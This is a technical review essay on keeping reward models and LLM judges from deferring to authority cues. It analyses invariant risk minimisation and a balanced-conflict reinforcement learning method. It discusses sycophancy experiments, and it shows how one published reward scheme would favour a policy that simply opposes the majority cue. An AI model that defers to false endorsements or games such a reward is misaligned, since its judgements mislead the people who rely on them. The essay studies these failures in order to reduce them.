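Zhou and colleagues measure variation between environments with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. For given values of the invariant features, each spurious feature's gap is the difference between its highest and lowest average across environments. The parameter $\gamma$ is the root mean square, over the data, of the largest gap among the spurious features. In the running example, when content points to "correct", the endorsement $a$ averages 0.3 in one environment and 0.4 in the other, so $\gamma$ is 0.1.

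The number of examples needed per environment then scales as

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Well below $n^*$, every estimator has an error that stays above a constant. The theorem assumes Gaussian data and variation in every spurious direction, so it is only a rough guide to endorsements. Still, reliabilities of 84% and 86% would give a $\gamma$ of 0.02, and the formula would then call for 25 times as many examples as reliabilities of 80% and 90%.

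Their synthetic tests support this. With four invariant features among 20, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the rate expected from random selection, to 100%. In a separate comparison, ten times as much data raised the share from 70% to 100%. A developer with several similar sources of preference data would therefore probably gain more from adding one very different source than from collecting a larger sample.

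Even when the data determine the invariant part, an efficient algorithm may not find it. Zhou and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain search problem, which is to find a few useful features among many useless ones. They turn each instance of this problem into a set of environments by adding one cue whose link with the label changes between environments. Exhaustive search recovers the invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but an efficient algorithm that did so would also solve the search problem, contradicting the assumption.

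This barrier depends on the assumption and concerns worst cases. In the construction, the hard part is finding the content, since a simple covariance reveals the changing cue. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents much of the content, so the barrier is probably not its main problem. Approximate methods can also handle large datasets. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that finding exact invariance is NP-hard, but its approximate method handled gene data with 6,169 features.

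Authority cues may well meet this first condition, since endorsements on a moderated medical forum are presumably right more often than those in advertisements. However, the developer needs to know which source each pair came from and must not have balanced the cue to 50% reliability in every source.

### There must be enough environments

Now suppose each answer carries two endorsements, one from a professor and one from a published study, with independent errors. At the first site the professor is 80% reliable and the study 90%. At the second site the figures are swapped. The reliability of each endorsement therefore differs between sites, but the number of favourable endorsements is a stable predictor. At both sites, an answer with two favourable endorsements has a 97.3% chance of being correct, and an answer with one favourable and one unfavourable endorsement has a 50% chance.

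A model that uses content and this count satisfies the exact constraint and is 91.5% accurate in training, against 75% for content alone, so IRM selects it. If both endorsements later become 10% reliable, the model's accuracy falls to 14.5%. A third training site where both were 80% reliable would have shown that the count is not invariant, because two favourable endorsements would be right only 94.1% of the time there.

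Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version. In their model, a label $y=\pm1$ generates invariant features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. Let $d_e$ be the number of environmental features and $E$ the number of training environments. When the model's input is a linear mixture of the features, the best invariant predictor is the global optimum of the IRM objective if and only if $E > d_e$, apart from degenerate cases.

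The proof is similar to the example. A weighted sum of environmental features looks stable only if its best coefficient is the same in every environment, so each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. If there are no more environments than features, some set of weights satisfies all the equations. The resulting predictor also has a lower training loss than the invariant one, because it uses the extra information in the environmental features.

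Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor. In the two-endorsement example, a model that used only the count and picked at random when the endorsements disagreed would be 85% accurate.

Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In the experiments where two environments were enough, they suspected that no representation could match across both without extracting the causal invariance. They also suggested that requiring invariance for a larger family of classifiers would eliminate more false solutions. A larger family would not help with the professor and the study, because the count gives identical probabilities at both sites and so meets the requirement for every classifier.

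The number of environments an authority cue requires depends on what counts as a dimension. "Professor", "doctor" and "studies show" would act as one feature if their links with correctness always strengthened and weakened in proportion. But if every journal and institution has its own record, and these records change independently between sites, there are thousands of dimensions. The real number is probably in between, and a typical preference dataset is unlikely to have even a hundred usable sources. IRM's uneven effect on the two actors' names suggests that a model doesn't necessarily treat similar cues as one feature.

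For nonlinear models, counting environments is not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores environmental features close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. It differs from the invariant predictor on at most a fraction

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of training inputs, where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the region that counts as close. With 768 environmental features and $\epsilon = 1.5$, that is about 4 inputs in 100 billion. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so no realistic sample would reveal the difference. In a sufficiently distant environment, the predictor behaves like ERM on almost every input, and if the cue's link with the label is strongly reversed there, it is wrong almost every time.

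The theorem guarantees that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. A reward model could plausibly resemble this predictor by learning to ignore the familiar phrases "experts agree" and "studies show", yet still defer to a certificate from an invented regulator in a format that was absent from training.

### The penalty must stand in for the constraint

The IRMv1 penalty detects only general overconfidence or underconfidence, so errors of opposite kinds can cancel within an environment and leave no penalty.

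A change to the running example shows this. Let content be 95% reliable instead of 75%, and keep the endorsement at 80% and 90%. The invariant score is now $2.94c$. But the score $2.94c + 2.04a$ also has zero penalty in both environments, although its probabilities are wrong in each:

| Signals | Model's probability of "correct" | True probability, 80% environment | True probability, 90% environment |
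|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to "correct" | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| $C$ points to "correct", $A$ to "wrong" | 71.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% |

In the 80% environment, the model is slightly too confident when the signals agree and not confident enough when they conflict. In the 90% environment, both errors are reversed. This score violates the exact constraint because the last two columns differ. But the IRMv1 objective is lower for this score than for the invariant score at every value of $\lambda$, since both have zero penalty and its average loss is 0.14 instead of 0.20.

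Adding more environments of this kind would not help, because the derivative inside the penalty is linear in the endorsement's reliability. If it is zero at two reliabilities, it is zero at all of them. These false solutions appear once content is more than about 92% reliable, so IRMv1 can retain an endorsement when it is least needed. In this example the endorsement never changes a verdict, but reversing it moves the score by 4.08 points.

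Even an exact solution of IRM's two-level objective can fail to minimise the worst-case loss. This happens in one of the counterexamples that Kamath and co-authors published in 2021, which Toyota and Fukumizu discuss in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023). They also prove that an exact solution does minimise the worst-case loss under certain conditions, without assuming linearity or Gaussian data. The theorem requires every representation that is invariant in training to be invariant in all environments. The training data must cover the full range of content, and the representation must have more dimensions than the content. For classification, every possible content must also leave at least two labels possible.

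This is the strongest general result in IRM's favour, but its first condition assumes that the problem of the professor and the study does not arise. Toyota and Fukumizu say that sufficient conditions for it are still unknown in their general setting. They also leave open whether IRMv1, the method a developer would run, finds an exact solution.

### Classification needs noise or overlap

The 2019 theorem covers regression, where the label is a quantity. A reward model learns from choices, and a choice shows only which side of a boundary an answer falls on. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proved in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the guarantee is weaker with this kind of label.

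Invariant features can be fully or partly informative about the label. They are fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, so that $Y \perp X \mid \Phi^*(X)$, where $\Phi^*$ extracts the invariant features. For a reward model, content would then be a sufficient statistic. They are partly informative if some other feature still helps predict the label, as the endorsement does in the running example. IRM tends to do well when the invariant features are partly informative, but both ERM and IRM can fail when they are fully informative.

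For example, suppose content is always right, so that $c$ equals the label, while the endorsement is 80% and 90% reliable as before. The score $c + 0.9a$ has the correct sign on every training example in both environments. Its error rate, the loss Ahuja and colleagues use for classification, is therefore zero in both, so it is optimal in each and satisfies the constraint. But if a user adds two false endorsements against a correct answer, so that $a = -2$, the score becomes $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$ and the model judges the correct answer to be wrong.

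Support overlap failed here. It requires the values a feature takes in deployment to have occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues proved that if all combinations of invariant and spurious features overlap, both ERM and IRM generalise, even though some of their solutions rely on the spurious features. If the spurious features don't overlap, both methods fail, even with infinitely many environments.

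The content of the training answers must also overlap with that of the answers the model will later judge. If the training answers are all clearly right or clearly wrong, many boundaries between the two groups fit equally well, and no algorithm is guaranteed to classify half-right answers correctly. Linear regression avoids this problem because the size of a numerical label shows how right an answer is, which a simple choice leaves out.

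The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that keep as little of the input as possible. Content and endorsement together contain more information than content alone, so among equally accurate models the bottleneck selects the one that ignores the endorsement. Ahuja and colleagues implement it by adding the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 loss. On one linear test with three environments, the bottleneck reduced the error rate from 42% to zero for ERM and from 45% to zero for IRM. With six environments, ERM with the bottleneck had an error rate of 2%, but the bottleneck only reduced IRM's error from 46% to 43%, so combining it with IRM requires careful tuning.

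It is unclear which situation applies to preference data. Ahuja and colleagues expect most human-labelled datasets to be fully informative, because people label what they see. They make an exception for blurred images, where annotators may rely on the background instead. An annotator who cannot follow a proof and trusts the professor instead is doing much the same.

Disagreement between annotators satisfies Toyota and Fukumizu's condition for classification because it leaves more than one label possible. Support overlap is harder to secure because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers and is likely to produce longer and more emphatic appeals to authority than any in the training data.

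### Invariance does not single out the causes

Even with unlimited data and the exact constraint, several sets of features can be invariant. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) showed that, under two conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its effects, direct or indirect. The direct causes are the smallest such set, but any variable that is not an effect of $Y$ can be added without breaking invariance.

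Either condition can fail while the other holds. The first requires that, for every set of variables containing an effect of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given that set differs between at least two environments. Otherwise, the effect will appear stable. The second requires the same kind of difference for every set that omits a cause of $Y$. Otherwise, the incomplete set will appear stable. In a simulation where the second condition failed, the average overlap between the selected variables and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

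Patel tested the theory on small random models with eight variables and three causes. Adding a variable that was not an effect of $Y$ to the causes produced a set that passed the invariance test in 92% to 100% of cases. The theory predicts 100%, so these passes are not a fault of the test. In a harder simulation with 1,000 variables and four causes, linear IRMv1 found none of the causes at any sample size. However, IRMv1 was not designed to select variables, and each setting had only eight runs.

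Given the right environments, the constraint excludes an endorsement by an expert who checked the answer, because the endorsement is an effect of correctness. A statement that a physician *wrote* the answer is not such an effect, because the writer's training came before the answer. If the model also has all the content that determines correctness, adding the writer's credentials keeps the feature set invariant. The credentials then add no information about correctness, so using them does not lower the loss.

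But a real reward model misses some errors, and a writer's expertise helps predict which ones. Whether IRM drops the credentials then depends on how much their predictive value varies between sources. A developer who wants credentials to have no effect on the score cannot rely on invariance alone.

### The model must not recognise the environment

If the style of the text reveals which site an answer came from, a large network can learn the right weight on endorsements for each site, scoring answers by $1.10c + 1.39a$ at the first and $1.10c + 2.20a$ at the second. Each formula is the best possible for its own site, so the IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero. The model also satisfies the exact constraint, because answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct are correct 80% of the time at either site. Its loss is also slightly lower than ERM's. But at a new site where endorsements are 10% reliable,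 its accuracy is 10% with either formula.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed a similar failure with coloured digits in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). Shape was again 75% reliable, but one training environment contained 90% positive labels and the other 10%. The environment therefore predicted the label better than shape did, and colour helped to identify the environment. Once colour was a stronger predictor than shape, IRM's accuracy on new data fell sharply. Balancing the two classes within each environment did not fix this. In the original coloured digits of 2019, the training environments were too similar for a network to tell apart, which helps explain why IRM worked there.

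Preference pairs block the simplest form of this shortcut, a bonus for the site itself, because both answers in a pair normally come from the same site and the bonus cancels. But if the model gives endorsements more weight on some sites than on others, that effect does not cancel when only one answer contains an endorsement.

Invariance can only be checked where environments overlap. Patel notes that if an environment never contains certain inputs, nothing constrains the distribution of the label for those inputs there. If physicians appear only on the medical site and senior engineers only on the programming site, the labels for either group can't be compared across the two sites. The need for overlap conflicts with the need for variation, because the sources that differ most in reliability are likely to differ in topic and style too.

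Guo and colleagues' remedy adds a term that makes the representations of same-label examples similar across environments. The term improved results on the coloured digits, and it would penalise site-specific scores. With real text it might also penalise differences in content, because correct answers about medicine have little in common with correct answers about programming.

A network can also make the penalty small by fitting the training data very closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in every environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change. With $L = 1$ and a loss of 0.01, the penalty cannot exceed 0.02 in any environment, whatever features the model uses. A reward model with billions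 of parameters can memorise even noisy preferences if training continues long enough. The text experiments that favoured IRM avoided this risk by training a single linear layer on a frozen model, so their results may not carry over to a fully trained reward model.

Yoshida and Slavakis propose calculating the squared derivative for each example before averaging and giving extra weight to the environment where it is largest. Their method outperformed other versions of IRM in simulations and on four image datasets, but they did not test it on text.

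### IRM against well-tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, also produced the best-known empirical challenge to IRM. Their 2020 study compared methods for generalising to new environments, and Yoshida and Slavakis cite it as evidence that IRM and its variants often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. When only the inputs change between environments and the label depends on them in the same way, ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. IRM has an advantage when the cue is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it.

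IRM does better in newer comparisons when there is one strong, known cue. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared methods on coloured digits, celebrity photographs where gender is a cue for blond hair (CelebA), and bird photographs where the background is a cue for the type of bird (Waterbirds). One of the methods was group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group of examples currently has the highest. The figures are accuracies on the worst group.

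| Dataset and setting | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, no variation in the cue | 54% | 61% | not reported |
| Coloured digits, large variation | 76% | 84% | not reported |
| CelebA, strong shared bias | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, no shared bias | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, strong shared bias | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, no shared bias | 84% | 86% | 87% |

IRM beat ERM in every row, even in the first, where it led by seven points although the cue did not vary. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than finding invariant features, perhaps from a general restraint on confident scores. In the photograph datasets, Zhou and colleagues label the settings without shared bias "high diversity". Removing the shared bias helped ERM more than IRM, so these rows are weak evidence about whether variation between environments makes IRM work.

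Group DRO did better than IRM in all four photograph settings, but it requires a developer to know the cue and mark which examples contain it. IRM needs only the source of each example. When the cue is known, such as an explicit endorsement, this labelling is feasible, so IRM loses most of its main practical advantage.

### The conditions applied to authority cues

The table refers to ordinary preference data, in which nobody has deliberately varied or balanced the endorsements.

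| Condition | Result if it fails | Does an authority cue meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's reliability varies between environments | The cue passes as invariant at any sample size | Probably, if the data record their sources |
| Environments outnumber the independent kinds of cue | A combination of unstable cues looks stable | Probably not, because experts and institutions are numerous and sources few |
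| The IRMv1 penalty matches the exact constraint | A score that uses the cue has zero penalty | Not reliably, and the running example fails when content is more than about 92% reliable |
| Labels are noisy, or deployment resembles training | Models that use the cue make no training errors but fail on new inputs | Partly: annotators disagree, but a policy can write stronger appeals than any in training |
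| The cue is an effect of correctness | Invariance permits the cue | Yes for an expert who checked the answer, no for the writer's credentials |
| The model cannot recognise the environment or memorise the labels | The model learns how far to trust the cue at each source, or fits the data so closely that the penalty vanishes | Probably not for a large model trained on text from distinctive sources |

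## The case for balancing the cue

Invariant risk minimisation needs sources of data in which endorsements differ in reliability, but a developer who writes endorsements into the training data can choose their reliability. In the running example, an endorsement that agrees with correctness exactly half the time has a weight of $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so ordinary training arrives at the content score $1.10c$ without environment labels or a penalty. The endorsement doesn't help predict correctness unless something else in the data links the two.

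The main statement of this view is *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. Its method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), trains a policy, not a reward model, to answer questions with two options, so its results apply to reward models only by analogy. The paper's subtitle refers to "Robust LLM Judges", but a version retitled for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Treat Bias as Noise*, is more cautious. Its subtitle refers to "LLM Reasoning" instead, and its abstract describes language models as "being considered" as automated evaluators.

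### An earlier experiment with professors

The idea is older than EIT. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts in which a user gives an opinion on a claim and asks whether the model agrees. In their example, the user is a Stanford professor with a doctorate from MIT who denies that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They built true and false claims from 17 public datasets and made the user's opinion independent of whether the claim was true.

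Before this training, most of the models rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956,446 when it was presented alone, but tended to accept it when a user who said they were a mathematics professor agreed with it. Afterwards, the larger models rejected such claims almost every time, although the new training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, started accepting all of them. On political and philosophical questions with no correct answer, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

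The professor here is the user, not an outside source, so this problem is related to authority cues but different. Because the user was wrong every time in the arithmetic test, a model that had learned to contradict professors would have scored as well as one that had learned to ignore them.

### Balanced conflict data

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* defines epistemic independence as the ability to make judgements that do not vary with spurious signals in the prompt and that rely on reasoning about the task instead. For a policy $\pi$, a question $x$, a cue that supports option $b$ and an answer $y$, this amounts to

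$$\pi(y \mid x, b) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

Balanced conflict sampling makes the cue support the right option in half of the training prompts, so $P(b = y^*) = 1/2$, where $b$ is the option the cue supports and $y^*$ is the right one. The argument for EIT is that reinforcement learning on this data makes the model's answers independent of the cue, because a policy that relies on the cue gets less reward than one that reasons its way to the answer.

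The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that normally have ten options. The researchers cut each question to one right and one wrong option. They trained two open Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. They kept 246 questions from the same subjects for validation and tested on 432 from biology, computer science, economics and health.

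Training used only consensus cues, such as a line after the options saying that 90% of people believe one of them is better. The researchers wrote 24 templates and varied the percentage between 50% and 100%, so that the model could not simply memorise a format. The tests added three kinds of cue that they counted as unseen:

- Authority cues, from more than 30 templates, attach a phrase such as "field experts recommend option B" to the text of one option.
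- Distraction cues add an irrelevant personal detail, for example that someone collects vintage stamps.
- Position tests swap the order of the options.

However, the model had already seen some authority cues. One consensus template reads "Experts generally agree on X", and another begins with "Studies show". The authority results therefore measure transfer to new wording and a new place in the prompt more than transfer to a new idea.

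### The reward and the update

The total reward for a response is $R = R_{\text{struct}} + R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{ind}}$. The format term $R_{\text{struct}}$ is 0.1 if the response sets out its reasoning in the required form. The accuracy term $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1.0 for a correct answer. The independence term $R_{\text{ind}}$ depends on whether the cue is right:

- If the cue supports the wrong option, a correct answer earns an extra $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, and following the cue costs 0.5.
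- If the cue supports the right option, a wrong answer costs $\gamma_2 = 0.3$, and a correct answer earns nothing extra.

Leaving out the format term, which a well-formed response earns either way, the totals are:

| | Policy picks the cued option | Policy picks the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Cue is wrong | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The researchers gave no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue because they did not want the policy to learn to follow cues. They set $\gamma_1$ above $\gamma_2$ because they considered resisting a wrong cue more important than avoiding contrarian answers.

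The policy learns through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. EIT samples $G = 8$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_8$ and computes their average reward $\bar R$. It then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R(y_i) - \bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

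Responses that receive more than the group's average reward become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If all eight responses receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A small penalty (weight 0.0005) discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. The reward levelled off after about 110 steps for the larger model and 70 for the smaller one, and the researchers used the models from those points.

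### Results on trained and untrained cues

The table gives results on the test subjects before and after EIT. Without any cue, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 84.3% to 85.1% for the smaller one.

| Model and cue | Accuracy, cue right | Accuracy, cue wrong | Robustness rate, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, consensus (trained) | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 63.6% → 80.0% |
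| 4B, authority | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 68.5% → 72.9% |
| 4B, distraction | 78.8% → 77.5% | 45.9% → 85.0% | 40.6% → 79.7% |
| 1.7B, consensus (trained) | 81.4% → 85.2% | 68.3% → 78.4% | 58.0% → 76.2% |
| 1.7B, authority | 85.2% → 84.2% | 70.4% → 80.5% | 63.9% → 77.7% |
| 1.7B, distraction | 80.5% → 81.9% | 70.8% → 77.1% | 62.5% → 68.7% |

Training clearly reduced the effect of consensus cues. Before training, a wrong majority lowered the larger model's accuracy by 6.9 points compared with no cue. After training, it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. The trained model scored 83.3% under wrong consensus cues, while two bigger untrained models from the same family scored 72.5% (8 billion parameters) and 75.2% (14 billion).

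The authority results are mixed. In the smaller model, EIT reduced the accuracy lost to a wrong authority cue from 13.9 points to 4.6, so training on majorities did help against experts. In the larger model, the loss rose from 3.9 points to 8.8, because accuracy increased by 7.4 points without cues but only 2.5 points with wrong authority cues. If the standard is no loss when the cue is wrong, EIT made the larger model worse on authority cues, although its robustness rate improved.

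The robustness rate can hide this because it counts changes in both directions. With two options, every changed choice goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Before training, 31.5% of the larger model's choices changed under a wrong authority cue and accuracy fell by 3.9 points, which implies that about 18% went from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right. After training, the figures were about 18% and 9%. On this calculation, the model followed misleading experts about as often as before, and the whole gain in robustness came from fewer changes towards the right answer.

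The calculation assumes that every response named one of the options and that all the figures cover the same questions. At least one of these assumptions may be wrong, because a cue favouring the wrong option should not correct 14% of answers when only 23% were wrong before the cue was added. The loss of accuracy is the safer measure, and it supports the same conclusion.

The most striking result, on distraction cues, is doubtful. The untrained 4B model's four distraction figures on the test set are within a tenth of a point of its figures on the validation set, although the two sets cover different subjects. No other cue's figures match this closely, so someone probably copied the numbers from one table to the other. In a separate test with all ten options, the untrained model already kept 91.4% of its choices under wrong distraction cues, and EIT raised this to 98.4%.

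Authority cues did more damage with ten answer options than with two. When the cue endorsed a wrong answer, the untrained model kept only 37.5% of its choices, and the trained model kept 50.8%. The gain from training was larger than with two options, but the endorsement still changed almost half of the trained model's answers.

EIT did not reduce bias toward the first option. Before training, the larger model was right 93.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 47.7% when it came second. After training, the figures were 90.4% and 40.9%. A reward model that scores one answer at a time does not have this problem, but the result shows how specific the training was. *Treat Bias as Noise* lists verbosity instead of position among its unseen cues.

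The researchers retrained the 4B model with three random seeds. Robustness to wrong authority cues was 75.4%, 72.2% and 73.6%, with a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 69.7% to 77.7%. The untrained model's 68.5% is just below this interval, but the interval covers only variation between training runs. With 432 questions, each percentage also has a standard error of about two points from the choice of questions, so the gain on authority cues might be small or absent. The gain on consensus cues is much too large for this error to matter, although the three seeds gave 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.7%, all below the 80.0% in the main results.

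### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* attributes part of EIT's success to reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written responses that reason correctly despite a consensus cue. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy without cues from 84.3% to 52.1%. On the larger model the two methods were fairly close, with accuracy under wrong authority cues of 74.2% after fine-tuning and 75.6% after EIT.

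The robustness rates were 68.8% and 72.9%, and the researchers concluded that only EIT transfers to authority cues. All the test figures for the fine-tuned 4B model are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they come from 128 questions. With a sample that small, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Instructing a model to resist social pressure was even less reliable. The instruction cut the larger model's validation accuracy from 66.2% to 40.9% on prompts without a cue.

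The researchers also examined 50 reasoning traces per method. Fine-tuned models stated that they were judging independently in 89% of traces but carried out an explicit check, such as a calculation, in only 12%. For EIT, the figures were 72% and 91%. The untrained models often derived the right answer and then abandoned it when they reached the endorsement, so their errors came mostly from deferring to it rather than from a lack of knowledge.

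These counts show that EIT changed how the policy writes, but the checks it writes are not always sound. In one published example, the question is whether clocks on a fast spaceship passing Earth appear slow from Earth or from the Moon, and "authoritative analysis" recommends the Moon. The EIT model rejects the recommendation on the grounds that the Moon is far away and in a different frame of reference. This is a poor argument, because the Moon moves slowly relative to Earth and the clocks would appear slow from there too. In training, such a response would still earn full reward, because the reward checks only the format and the final choice.

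### What balance does without the extra reward

Two ablations, each removing one part of the method, separate the effect of the balanced data from that of the reward. In the first, every training cue supported the wrong option. The resulting policy resisted misleading cues very well, but when the cue was right, its accuracy fell about 20% below the untrained model's because it had learned to pick whatever the majority rejected. Balancing the data, with correct cues in half of the prompts, prevented this.

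Balancing the data did much less to remove the deference the model started with. When the researchers kept the balanced data but dropped the independence reward, robustness to wrong consensus cues was 65.8%, compared with 80.0% for full EIT and 63.6% for the untrained model. Balanced data with rewards for accuracy and format therefore produced only 2.2 of the 16.4 points gained. This fits poorly with EIT's stated core principle that the cue must not predict reward. The accuracy reward already met that condition, because a policy that always followed the cue would have been right half the time.

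A likely reason is that deferring doesn't lower a policy's expected reward when it can't tell which option is right. With an accuracy reward alone, choosing the cued option then earns 0.5 on average, the same as choosing the other option or choosing at random.

The GRPO update has the same gap. If four of eight responses follow the cue, each of them scores 0.5 above the group's average when the cue is right and 0.5 below it when the cue is wrong. These cancel over balanced data, so a model that already defers to the cue can keep doing so. The remaining penalty for drifting from the original model also favours continued deference. Deference loses reward only on questions the model can answer, because there it gives up correct answers whenever the cue is wrong.

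Wei and colleagues had already dealt with models that were unsure of the answer. They reasoned that a model can't learn that a claim's truth is independent of a professor's opinion unless it knows whether the claim is true, and that it might otherwise learn to answer at random whenever it sees an opinion. They therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims without opinions and removed every claim that it got wrong. With this filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM was almost perfect on false sums endorsed by a professor, but it behaved erratically without the filter. EIT instead keeps the hard questions and changes the reward.

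A reward model trained on balanced pairs should not have this gap, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the difference between scores as well as its sign. If an endorsement adds 1.73 points to one of two answers that the model would otherwise score equally, the loss is 0.16 when the endorsement is right and 1.89 when it is wrong, which averages 1.03 on balanced pairs. Without the endorsement's effect, the loss would be 0.69. Deferring to an uninformative endorsement therefore raises the loss when the model is unsure, so training will reduce the weight the model gives it. The weak result for balance in the EIT ablation may thus understate what balanced data would do for a reward model, although no experiment with EIT has tested this.

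An October 2026 experiment on image scoring fits this explanation. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to score the visual quality of images. The models received one of the rewards when their score was close enough to the average rating from human viewers. The researchers added text cues to the training prompts. When a cue was correlated with the human ratings, the models became more accurate by exploiting it, even if its wording had nothing to do with quality. The same text had little effect on them when it was unrelated to the ratings.

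Here an uninformative cue lost its influence without any special penalty for following it. This may be because the models had to predict a specific number. When the right score is uncertain, a model does best by predicting near the middle of the plausible range, and following a random cue would usually move its prediction away from there. These cues may also have had little influence on the models to begin with, whereas expert opinion tends to influence language models even before any reward training.

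### The reward favours opposing the cue

Balanced data make the cue uninformative about the answer, but EIT's independence reward is not neutral between following a cue and opposing it. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses its published reward values.

Let $q$ be the probability, in the policy's view, that the cued option is right. Leaving out the format reward, the expected rewards are

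$$\text{follow: } \; q - 0.5(1-q) = 1.5q - 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{oppose: } \; -0.3q + 1.5(1-q) = 1.5 - 1.8q$$

Following and opposing the cue have equal expected reward at $q = 2/3.3 \approx 0.61$. Below that, opposing the cue earns more. If the policy has no information about the answer, so that $q = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.25 for following the cue, 0.60 for opposing it, and 0.425 for ignoring it and tossing a coin.

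*Making Bias Non-Predictive* states that under this reward "the optimal policy must ignore b entirely", where b is the cue. This is true only for questions the policy can answer fairly well. If content alone gives the right answer with probability $p$, a policy that ignores the cue earns $1.65p - 0.4$ on average. Always choosing the option that the majority rejects earns 0.60, so ignoring the cue is better only if $p$ is above 0.61. Ignoring the cue is therefore the best policy with the 75% content signal of the running example, but always opposing the majority is better with a 55% signal.

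In effect, the reward subtracts 0.43 from the log-odds of whichever option the cue supports. A neutral reward would need $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$, for example a penalty of 1.0 instead of 0.3 for a wrong answer when the cue is right. That would remove the incentive to oppose the cue, but an unsure policy would again be indifferent between the options, as with the accuracy reward alone. The asymmetry in EIT probably works because it counters an existing tendency to follow the cue.

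The size of that push depends on how GRPO scales reward differences. When four of eight responses follow the cue, each of the four scores 1.0 below the group's average if the cue is wrong and 0.65 above it if the cue is right, so training on balanced data makes following less likely. Many implementations also divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, which would turn them into −1 and +1 and cancel the effect completely. The published formula doesn't include this division, and the 14-point drop without the independence reward suggests that the researchers' code didn't either.

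The trained policy does not oppose consensus cues. After EIT, a correct majority cue raised the 4B model's accuracy by 7.5 points over no cue, slightly more than the 6.8 points before training. A policy that opposed the majority whenever it was unsure would have lost accuracy. Either training stopped before the push towards opposition had overcome the original deference, or the model still treats a majority as evidence, which keeps $q$ above 0.61 on many questions where its own reasoning is undecided. If the model still treats majorities as evidence, more training on balanced data could teach it that they are uninformative, and opposing them would then earn more reward. Longer training, or a model with less initial deference, might therefore change the published result.

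### The comparison with IRM

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* also compares EIT with IRM and group DRO. On authority cues, IRM had a robustness rate of 74.7%, against 72.9% for EIT. The gap is small, and one of EIT's three seeds reached 75.4%, so the two methods are about equal on this test, even though EIT is the one designed for such cues.

The result's implications for IRM depend on the environments, which the paper describes only as "bias-present" and "bias-absent". This split does not suit IRM, because IRM relies on comparing how reliable a cue is in each environment, and a cue's reliability can't be measured where the cue is missing.

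Suppose one environment in the running example has no endorsements and the other has endorsements that are 90% reliable. The score $1.10c + 2.20a$, with $a = 0$ where there is no endorsement, gives the correct probability for every input in both environments. It satisfies the exact IRM constraint and has a lower loss than a score that uses content alone, so IRM would select it and keep the endorsement at full weight. The same holds at any other reliability, with a different weight on $a$.

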